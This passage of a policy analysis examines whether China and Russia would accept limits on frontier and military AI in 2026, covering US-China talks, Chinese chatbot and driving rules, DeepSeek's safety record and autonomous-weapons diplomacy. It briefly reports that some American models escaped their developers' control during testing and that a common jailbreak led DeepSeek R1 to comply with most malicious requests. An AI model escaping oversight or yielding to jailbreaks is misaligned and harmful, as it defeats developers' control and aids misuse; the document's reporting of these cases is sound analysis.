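The Chinese objection is that the call to slow down comes from the side that is ahead and that already restricts China's chips. Amodei openly wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) notes that some analysts already regard the chip controls as a form of pacing forced on China alone. On this view, Amodei was asking China to add voluntary limits to those America already imposes on it.

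The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society was milder, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it from China while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

The essay came at a bad time, days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that America wanted a monopoly on AI. Chinese state media had been making similar complaints since June, when People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry just after the two presidents had agreed to start a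 dialogue.

This is a good objection to Amodei's package of measures, but it gives China no reason to refuse equal limits. There may also be a simpler reluctance behind it. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian, as repeated by The News International, that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He thinks Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't put it at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. If he is right, lifting the chip controls would end the complaint without making China want to slow down.

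The state broadcaster's two conditions for the September talks are easier to work with. It said Washington must separate real threats from competition and bind its own companies first. The first condition would let Chinese negotiators accept a limit on some dangerous capability without appearing to give up the race. The second demand is easy for China to make, since Chinese companies already need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. But these were only conditions for talking, so an American president who met both would have secured a serious conversation, with no promise that China would slow down.

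### Control without slowing

On 17 July, Xi gave the fullest statement of the official position when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American chip controls. He wanted China's AI to be like a fine horse that "gallops with both speed and stability".

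Xi therefore agrees with Amodei that humans must stay in control of AI, but he doesn't accept that this requires going slower. The disagreement is partly about facts. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the claim that researchers can't learn to control powerful models as fast as companies build them. If researchers can, speed and stability are compatible.

At the same conference Xi launched the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had signed its founding agreement the day before, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi's specific promises at the launch were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI in several regions,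 and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, all of which would spread AI more widely. WAICO is good evidence that China wants a large part in writing the world's rules for AI, but it provides little evidence about whether China would accept a rule that slowed its own companies.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, came closer to the language of pacing after the September summit. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes a Newsweek interview in which he said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race". He also wanted the rivalry to be "a race of catching up with one another", an idea that would appeal to the country that is behind. Xie did not say when either country should use the brakes, and installing them would not commit either one to slowing down.

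Chinese commentators have been franker about the limits of cooperation. Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary in the financial newspaper Yicai on where China and the United States could cooperate, calls it unrealistic to ask either country to stop competing over chips, frontier models or military technology. He instead wants rules to manage the competition, with strict limits in the most sensitive areas and a list of subjects for joint work, including safety testing, crisis communication, and research on climate and energy. Like Jervis, he warns of a security dilemma.

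### Two ideas of risk

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. In its article on Guo's remarks, ABC News also quoted the head of China's Ministry of State Security calling for faster work on a system to manage "AI security risks". That might refer to AI systems that escape human control, foreign spies with better software, or both.

CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), an essay on the "low-hanging fruit" of US-China AI cooperation by the broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian account, treats the two countries' different views of AI risk as a serious obstacle. Chinese standard-setters sort risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that come from its use, and those that follow from widespread use, while American lists are organised differently. According to the essay, the two sides mean different things by "major risk" because Americans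 worry about a catastrophe for humanity and Chinese officials worry about specific harms in everyday use. It adds that few Chinese people take part in the Western AI safety community, even though its members often discuss China.

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that each country promotes the definition of AI's greatest risk that suits it. Countries can do this because experts have no way to settle which AI risk is greatest, whereas they can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon. In Dong's view, American talk of existential danger from frontier models makes Silicon Valley both the source of the problem and an essential partner in solving it, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good suits a country that wants to weaken Western control of the rules. Dong doubts that a single worldwide agreement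 is possible and would rather let different systems of regulation compete and learn from one another.

Her argument explains much of the diplomacy, but a definition can serve someone's interests and still be right. Oil and solar companies both describe climate change in ways that suit them, and their descriptions don't change how fast the planet warms. If AI systems can escape human control, they will be as dangerous in China as in the United States, however each government defines the risk.

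### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each meeting added something on AI.

| 2026 | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit | Agreement to start an official dialogue |
| September | Trade consultations in the United States | First session of the dialogue |
| Late September | Washington summit | A standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
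| 10 November | Bessent's speech in New York | Plans to compare ways of testing models before release |
| 18–19 November | Shenzhen summit | "Minimum guardrails", which nobody defined, and an understanding about humans in military decisions |

The first session was part of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it along with tariff reductions and a new investment council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On the American side, Bessent was responsible for both subjects. This gives AI safety a regular place in meetings that both governments care about. It also ties AI safety to the economic bargaining that Thorbecke wanted to keep separate, so a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could halt the AI dialogue.

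A person close to the Chinese negotiators told CCTV News that time was tight at the session, so the two sides mainly set out their attitudes and concerns and left specific questions for November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments from the end of the summit. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence" throughout and said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), while China's State Council wrote "AI". This difference is harmless, but it would matter more if the two governments published different accounts of what counts as a serious incident or which systems a limit covers.

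The two governments have yet to say what counts as a serious incident. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The broadcaster's essay raises similar questions from the Chinese side, calling for the governments to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what follows if it stays silent. It also calls for agreement on what counts as a severe loss of control, which resembles the shared definition of a threat that the Center for American Progress proposed. Such a definition is probably a realistic agenda item, since both Chinese state media and an American think tank want it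 discussed.

Bessent's speech on 10 November prepared the ground for Shenzhen. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the need for joint risk management to grow as the technology advanced. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a report on the same speech, noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

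The Shenzhen summit did not change that. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the account described no specific mechanism. Bessent presented the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements. In the same interview, carried by AsiaOne, he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

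The second session of the dialogue may not have taken place in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still listed the next session as set for November. Gilad Abiri suggested in the article that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first agenda item that could delay anyone, since a company that has to pass a test must wait for the result.

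None of the known commitments slows development in either country. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that she expected little more. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have declared AI vital to their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defend the talks for a different reason, which is that they give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That argument may win over sceptics in Congress, but it will hardly reassure Chinese officials who already suspect that the talks have another purpose.

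The talks have still led the two governments to agree to the incident channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security research centre told the broadcaster that the channel and preventing the misuse of AI were both in China's interest. China accepts safety measures that don't set it back in the race, but the talks have not yet included one that would.

### What Chinese scientists say, and whether they mean it

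Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three senior researchers, shows that some people in China worry about advanced AI, though many Americans assume that nobody there does.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research body with state backing. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of AI as capable as people, including that humans might lose control of it. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He later said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp when they could build a stronger shield, and he seemed to prefer speeding up defences to slowing down capabilities.

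Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line that equal progress would form on a graph of safety against capability. Taken literally, it would require a laboratory whose safety work fell behind to delay capability work until safety caught up, but Zhou has used it mainly to argue for more safety research.

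Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, has worried about weaker systems since at least 2022. Referring to deepfakes and biased algorithms, he said that year that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", although people had expected this to happen only when machines became about as intelligent as humans.

Logogram thinks such statements are unlikely to be meant to reassure foreigners, because most are in Chinese, untranslated, on Chinese platforms, and often from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. It finds it plausible that some scientists speak up to join a global class of far-sighted experts, and is more suspicious of those whose interest is recent and limited. Chinese scientists also rarely contradict the party in public. But they have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not yet settled its view, so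 the topics they choose are some evidence of what concerns them.

What they invest in is better evidence of their priorities than what they say. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, but his academy has produced relatively little safety research. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a financial reason to stress the danger.

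In February 2025 several of China's most prominent experts launched an official-looking platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They called it China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and America had set up. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drew on dozens of interviews to work out what it was for.

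They found that the Chinese association mainly represents China abroad. The British and American institutes test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, but the association showed few signs of taking on such work. It is a network of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Some of its members do test models for content that embarrasses China and for catastrophic risks, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

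Singer and colleagues regard the founders as sincere, and the association as a victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. They are less sure of the government's sincerity, and think it probably backed the association mostly to take part in global discussions. That seems fair, since Beijing gained a place at international meetings without imposing any safety requirements on Chinese developers. The association matters more for what it could lead to, because it puts people who fear losing control of AI in regular contact with officials who could act to reduce that risk.

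### Rules that delay products

Chinese officials can praise human control without giving anything up. Their conduct is better evidence of restraint when it means giving up something they want, such as growth, prestige or their position in the race with America.

China's rules for civilian AI have placed burdens on developers. The country has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Since August 2023, any company offering a text- or image-generating AI service that could influence Chinese public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it. For part of the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires the developer to compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those used in the test. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state.

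Baidu, a leading Chinese company, unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but these rules kept it from opening the chatbot to the general public until the end of August. The government evidently thought controlling chatbot output was worth a delay of several months in the most competitive part of the industry. It did relax one requirement in response to the industry. The draft published in April had required training data to be accurate, but the final version required only effective steps to improve its accuracy.

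However, these rules are limited evidence about whether China would slow down, because they apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company develops or uses internally. A Chinese laboratory could train a far more capable model and use it for AI research without registering it. The American models that escaped their developers' control in 2026 did so during testing, before China's registration rules would have applied.

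Leia Wang of Carnegie thinks Chinese regulators have moved this year from controlling what AI says to controlling what it does. In September 2026 China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, according to The News International. The new edition covers the risks of AI agents that act on their own, the cybersecurity threat from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, the process that alarmed the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Wang doubts, however, that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

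The framework is an advance on 2025, when people involved in the previous edition told Sheehan they did not yet know what they thought about losing control of AI. But earlier editions were guidance, and companies faced no penalties for ignoring them. Meanwhile, the latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. Companies therefore have a stronger financial incentive to follow the plan than the framework.

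### After a fatal crash

Automated driving is a better test of what Chinese regulators do when commercial AI hurts people, because the harm is visible and Beijing wants to lead the industry. In March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7, a popular electric car, hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the crash.

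Within three weeks the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them to stop advertising their systems as "autonomous" driving and to get approval before changing the driver-assistance software in cars they had already sold. This was a real burden on Chinese carmakers, which had been competing to sell such features and to improve them quickly with remote updates. The ministry slowed an industry it favours because people had died and the public was angry.

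That December the ministry still approved the first two car models allowed to drive themselves in limited conditions on certain roads. Both decisions fit Xi's formula of speed with stability. They suggest that Beijing might respond to an accident with frontier AI by quickly restricting the product, tightening supervision and then continuing development. Su of Omdia thinks China's central control of infrastructure and business may leave it better able than America to deal with an AI disaster.

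The Xiaomi case differs from frontier AI in two ways. Regulators acted after the crash, whereas pacing is meant to happen before a disaster that might leave no chance to respond. Restricting Xiaomi's updates also gave no advantage to an American rival in a contest that Beijing considers vital. The episode shows that China's government will accept commercial losses to protect its citizens at home, but it doesn't show that the government would accept a strategic disadvantage.

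### The laboratories' record

Chinese laboratories disclose less about safety than the official speeches suggest. By one count, only 3 of 13 had published safety evaluations. That count measures openness more than care, since a laboratory can test a model without publishing the results. The state-backed institutes that belong to the safety association also test models built by other organisations. But outsiders deciding whether to trust a Chinese promise can rely only on the published results.

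In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that succeeded the American safety institute, published a much-quoted comparison of several DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

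The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the tester belongs to a government competing with China. The figure is also less inconsistent with China's 95 percent refusal rule than it looks, because the Chinese standard measures how a model responds to questions it should refuse, while the American test measured what happened when someone tried to defeat the safeguards. A company can prepare thoroughly for the Chinese standard and still neglect deliberate attacks. DeepSeek also releases its models with open weights, so a determined user could remove the safeguards altogether, which gives the company less reason to strengthen them.

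The figure is also out of date, because DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, several generations of frontier models ago. Resistance to jailbreaks is only one part of safety. It shows how easily a criminal can misuse a model, but it is little evidence of whether the model will act against its developers. The best-documented failures of that second kind in 2026 involved American models, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them.

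The record weakens the hopeful claim that the Chinese leadership fears frontier AI as much as some American visitors believe. If it did, it could have ordered laboratories to publish their safety tests or strengthen their safeguards, which would have been much less disruptive than slowing down. It showed with Ernie Bot that it can make companies wait. It has apparently not done the same for catastrophic risks, which suggests that it considers them less urgent than political content or has not yet decided what to require.

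### A slowdown that Beijing chose

In its recent AI policy, China has given up the most by forgoing advanced American chips, for reasons unrelated to safety. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence, would help them train better models. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that orders had been scarce because China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in giving this explanation, but it is plausible because Beijing had told companies to avoid an earlier Nvidia chip in 2025.

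If it is right, Beijing has accepted slower progress at the frontier to gain independence from American suppliers, which it values more. That undermines the claim that China will never give up speed in AI, but it gives little reason to expect a safety agreement. Chinese leaders made this sacrifice because they believed that dependence on America was dangerous, and they expected to end up stronger. Before slowing down for safety, they would need to believe that uncontrolled AI is similarly dangerous and that an agreement to prevent it would also leave them stronger.

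## Whether China and Russia accept limits on military AI

Baidu could hope to win back the several months of business it lost when Chinese regulators kept Ernie Bot from the public, but an army that turns down a useful weapon may have to fight without it. The gains from military AI also come quickly. Software that finds targets faster helps in the next battle, while it may never cause an accident. Armies also keep their best systems secret, so neither side can easily see whether the other is holding back.

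The PLA is the army of the party, not of the Chinese state. Xi commands it through the Central Military Commission, and the ministries that regulate chatbots and driverless cars have no authority over it, so their record of regulating AI is weak evidence of what limits the PLA would accept. Xi can commit the PLA to limits without persuading a legislature, which helps a negotiator, but he could release it just as easily, and foreigners might not find out.

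### What the PLA is buying

Chinese planners call the military adoption of AI "intelligentization". Stokes (2024) described it to a US congressional commission as the last of three stages. The first, mechanization, means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and the second, informatization, means linking them to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization adds AI, quantum computing and other new technologies to the whole force. Xi wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and to be a world-class military by mid-century.

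The PLA's requests for proposals, which invite suppliers to bid for work, are some of the best public evidence of what it wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of these requests, published in 2023 and 2024, for *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA was seeking AI for every domain of war, including tools to advise commanders, improve sensors and merge data from many sources. In many requests, the PLA targeted American strengths. According to CSET's summary, it wanted to detect US naval forces on and under the sea and to counter American systems in space. It also wanted software to generate and detect deepfakes.

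*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how civilian companies and researchers supply some of this technology. DeepSeek is the best-known case. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's AI to carry out combat-support missions by itself. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a military contractor can adapt them without asking the company.

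The PLA's public procurement notices are good evidence that it intends to use AI almost everywhere, but they don't prove that it has working AI weapons. A request for proposals shows only what a unit wants, and even a product under contract may arrive late, work badly or never leave the laboratory. The PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft and submarines through Beijing in September 2025, which shows that the hardware exists but not how much it can do without an operator. The notices may also understate the programme, because the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive projects.

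### Chinese doubts and the party's wish for control

Chinese military experts are less confident about AI than the PLA's planned purchases suggest. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare. Several of the experts doubted that the PLA could build AI it could trust, protect its networks or keep its units communicating during an intense war. They also saw problems with its data and high-end sensors, and worried that its testing standards were too weak. Many feared that unreliable systems might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on China's own troops.

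The experts object to untrustworthy AI, not to military AI itself. CSET noted that many of them want the PLA to develop and use trustworthy systems. Money and engineering can reduce most of the problems they list, so their caution may fade as the technology improves. The articles also predate the current generation of models.

In July 2025, writers in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, were still warning that faulty humanoid robots could cause indiscriminate killings, and they called for research on the ethics of using them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a problem that better software would not fix, which is that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. An AI system that plans from their reports would lack whatever they left out.

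The party's wish for control may restrain the PLA for longer than doubts about quality. Party committees and political officers share authority with commanders throughout the PLA. Xi has also removed many senior generals, and in January 2026 the authorities placed Zhang Youxia, the PLA's highest-ranking officer, under investigation. If Xi doesn't trust his generals to act on their own, he has little reason to let a machine do so. Fast recommendations are also less useful to officers who must wait for permission to act on them, and Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may limit even the PLA's use of AI that only advises commanders.

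But the same distrust could make autonomy more attractive. A leader who fears his officers might prefer to send orders straight to machines, which can't be bribed or join a coup. War would add to the pressure, because a drone that needs an operator's permission can't attack once the enemy jams its radio link, and Chinese experts already doubt that the PLA could keep its communications open. The party's wish for control is therefore a good reason to expect restraint over launching a nuclear missile or starting a war, but a poor reason to expect it over what a drone does in its last few seconds of flight.

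### The promise about nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes the statement as brief and non-binding, and the two presidents set up no way to verify compliance. They gave up little, since there is no public evidence that either planned to let AI launch missiles. The statement is still useful because it gives officers and engineers in both countries a reason to object if anyone proposes to automate the decision.

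The commitment to human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret the radar and satellite data that a president relies on to judge whether missiles are on their way. It could also help find the submarines that carry the other side's missiles, and the PLA has asked suppliers for technology to detect American naval forces underwater. A country that feared losing its submarines might put its weapons on higher alert, leaving its human decision-makers less time to think.

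The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but Russia was not a party to either one. On 19 November 2026, Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The meeting was an opportunity to include Russia in the promise, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The planned dialogue would be a natural place to ask Russia to make the same promise.

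### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations. Summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023 have covered them too, along with other military uses of AI. The summit documents and the General Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up little by supporting them.

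| Commitment | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for responsible military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| "Blueprint for action", Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Did not endorse |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

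China backed the first summit document, which was very general, and declined the more detailed ones that followed. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its document. The United States was more willing than China until 2024 but has since become less willing. In 2025 it joined Russia and North Korea in voting against a UN resolution of a kind it had previously supported. Most other countries want rules, and 163 voted for the latest UN resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

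China's own proposal would restrict very little, although its abstentions make it look more open to limits than Russia or the United States. In 2022 its diplomats distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. They described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and China could ban it and still build drones that hunt for tanks by themselves, as long as somebody could call them back.

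In November 2026, supporters of binding rules pushed for them at a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one government can hold up an agreement. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

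The conference began with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blames on Russia. Four days later, Russia was still stalling, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). After all-night talks, delegates agreed to work on an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel and the United States as opponents alongside Russia.

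Russia obstructed the conference most openly. The United States, Britain, France and Germany also resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a summary of a Guardian report. The United States had also resisted limits at home, where the Pentagon dropped Anthropic rather than accept the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons.

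The war in Ukraine helps to explain Russia's refusal. Both armies heavily jam drones' radio links, which makes drones that can finish an attack by themselves much more useful. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select its own targets. It ran on an Nvidia computing module inside a Chinese-made minicomputer. The account comes from Russia's enemy, though Ukraine had wreckage to examine. It is better evidence of what the drone was designed to do than of how often the drone selects targets without human help. Ukraine also uses drones that can steer themselves through the final part of an attack after an operator has chosen the target.

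A ban would therefore take from Russia a weapon it is already using in a war it has not won. China is at peace and can more easily wait. But the PLA would expect heavy jamming in a war over Taiwan, and it might then most need the weapons it had given up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 sounds much broader than the nuclear promise. Its terms are uncertain because Bessent, the main source for it, described it in two ways. He said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as AsiaOne quoted him. A rule about any military decision would stop a drone from choosing a tank to attack by itself. A rule about major actions might cover only the order to begin a campaign, which no government is likely to leave to software.

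The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi repeated his general call to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing describes the agreement in its own words, Bessent's remarks are better evidence of what Washington thinks it obtained than of what the PLA has accepted.

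### Keeping an incident from spreading

The Chinese and U.S. militaries have done more practical work on how to talk to each other in a crisis. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the civilian channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced at the same time. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability between the countries more durable, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

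Officials from the Pentagon and the PLA then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides had still not finished the memorandum by mid-November. The Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration, so Washington seems to have caused some of this delay.

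Meanwhile, the Chinese and US militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well they had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

None of the published accounts of these talks mentions AI. Better communication could still help if an autonomous drone fired on a ship, because an officer could quickly tell the other side that nobody had ordered the attack. But the other side would have to answer, and it may not when relations are bad, which is when an accident would be most dangerous. In August 2022, for example, China suspended several military dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

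### What experts from both countries could agree on

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's security research centre have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Its members have gone into more detail than their governments. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision triggers the crisis, a weapon or other system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. The response may also rely on AI, creating another chance of failure.

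Governments can't deal with every possible failure at once, so Sisson suggests three ways to decide which to address first. They could rank dangers by risk, meaning probability multiplied by seriousness, though she concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could also count how many foreseeable scenarios lead to a crisis, or begin with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers to start with systems that are nearly ready while watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly.

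Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, explains why the two countries would struggle to enforce limits on the weapons themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell a military AI program from a civilian one, or a drone that uses AI from a drone that doesn't. Inspectors who looked closely enough to be sure might learn secrets that would help them defeat the system. He therefore favours measures that need little or no inspection:

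- advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems
- an exchange of testing principles, without the code
- set procedures for explaining an AI system's unintended actions
- ways to confirm that a message on a crisis line is not a deepfake
- a pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's

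Sun's proposals overlap with Kahl's. He wants the two sides to give notice of deployments, keep systematic records of errors, rehearse crises together and check whether an apparent attack was a malfunction. He would also keep humans in charge of nuclear command and of identifying targets for lethal attacks. They would either approve each action or supervise closely enough to step in. Surveillance and logistics could gradually run with less human control.

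He also warns that in many systems that nominally keep a human in charge, the person's role is little more than "formal approval or symbolic oversight". This warning applies directly to the Shenzhen understanding. An officer who has five seconds to accept a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to refuse. An agreement that requires only human involvement would permit this. A stricter agreement would have to specify how much time the officer gets and what information they see, and the other side would find it very hard to check either.

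The Chinese participants also use the term "red lines" in different ways. Sun means military uses of AI that every major power should ban. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, means sensitive areas in which the two countries should accept that they can't cooperate. An American who heard a Chinese official propose red lines would need to ask which meaning the official intended, because red lines in Xiao's sense might exclude weapons from the talks.

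None of these experts can commit a government, and the PLA does not have to follow the advice of Tsinghua professors. Their agreement is better evidence of which proposals a Chinese negotiator could defend at home than of what Beijing will accept. Even so, Sun goes further than either government has in public. He wants to restrain what he calls an "intelligentized arms race", whereas most of the measures he and Kahl both support would not limit what either military can build.

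### Which uses look open to limits

Limits look most acceptable where waiting for a human decision brings little disadvantage and a mistake could start a war that neither side wants. Nuclear launch is the clearest case, and China has already accepted a limit there. Peacetime encounters between ships and aircraft are probably the next best candidate. Neither country gains if a drone opens fire during an intercept, and the crew on the other side would see it happen. Notice of exercises and protection against faked messages should also be acceptable, since neither requires giving up a weapon.

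Limits look unlikely for AI that finds targets, advises commanders or breaks into networks, because it offers large gains and outsiders can't easily see it. The PLA is trying to buy a lot of it, and the United States used such software to help choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to do without it. Limits look equally unlikely for drones that finish an attack on their own while the war in Ukraine continues. Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests that it would block a binding rule even if China and the United States wanted one.

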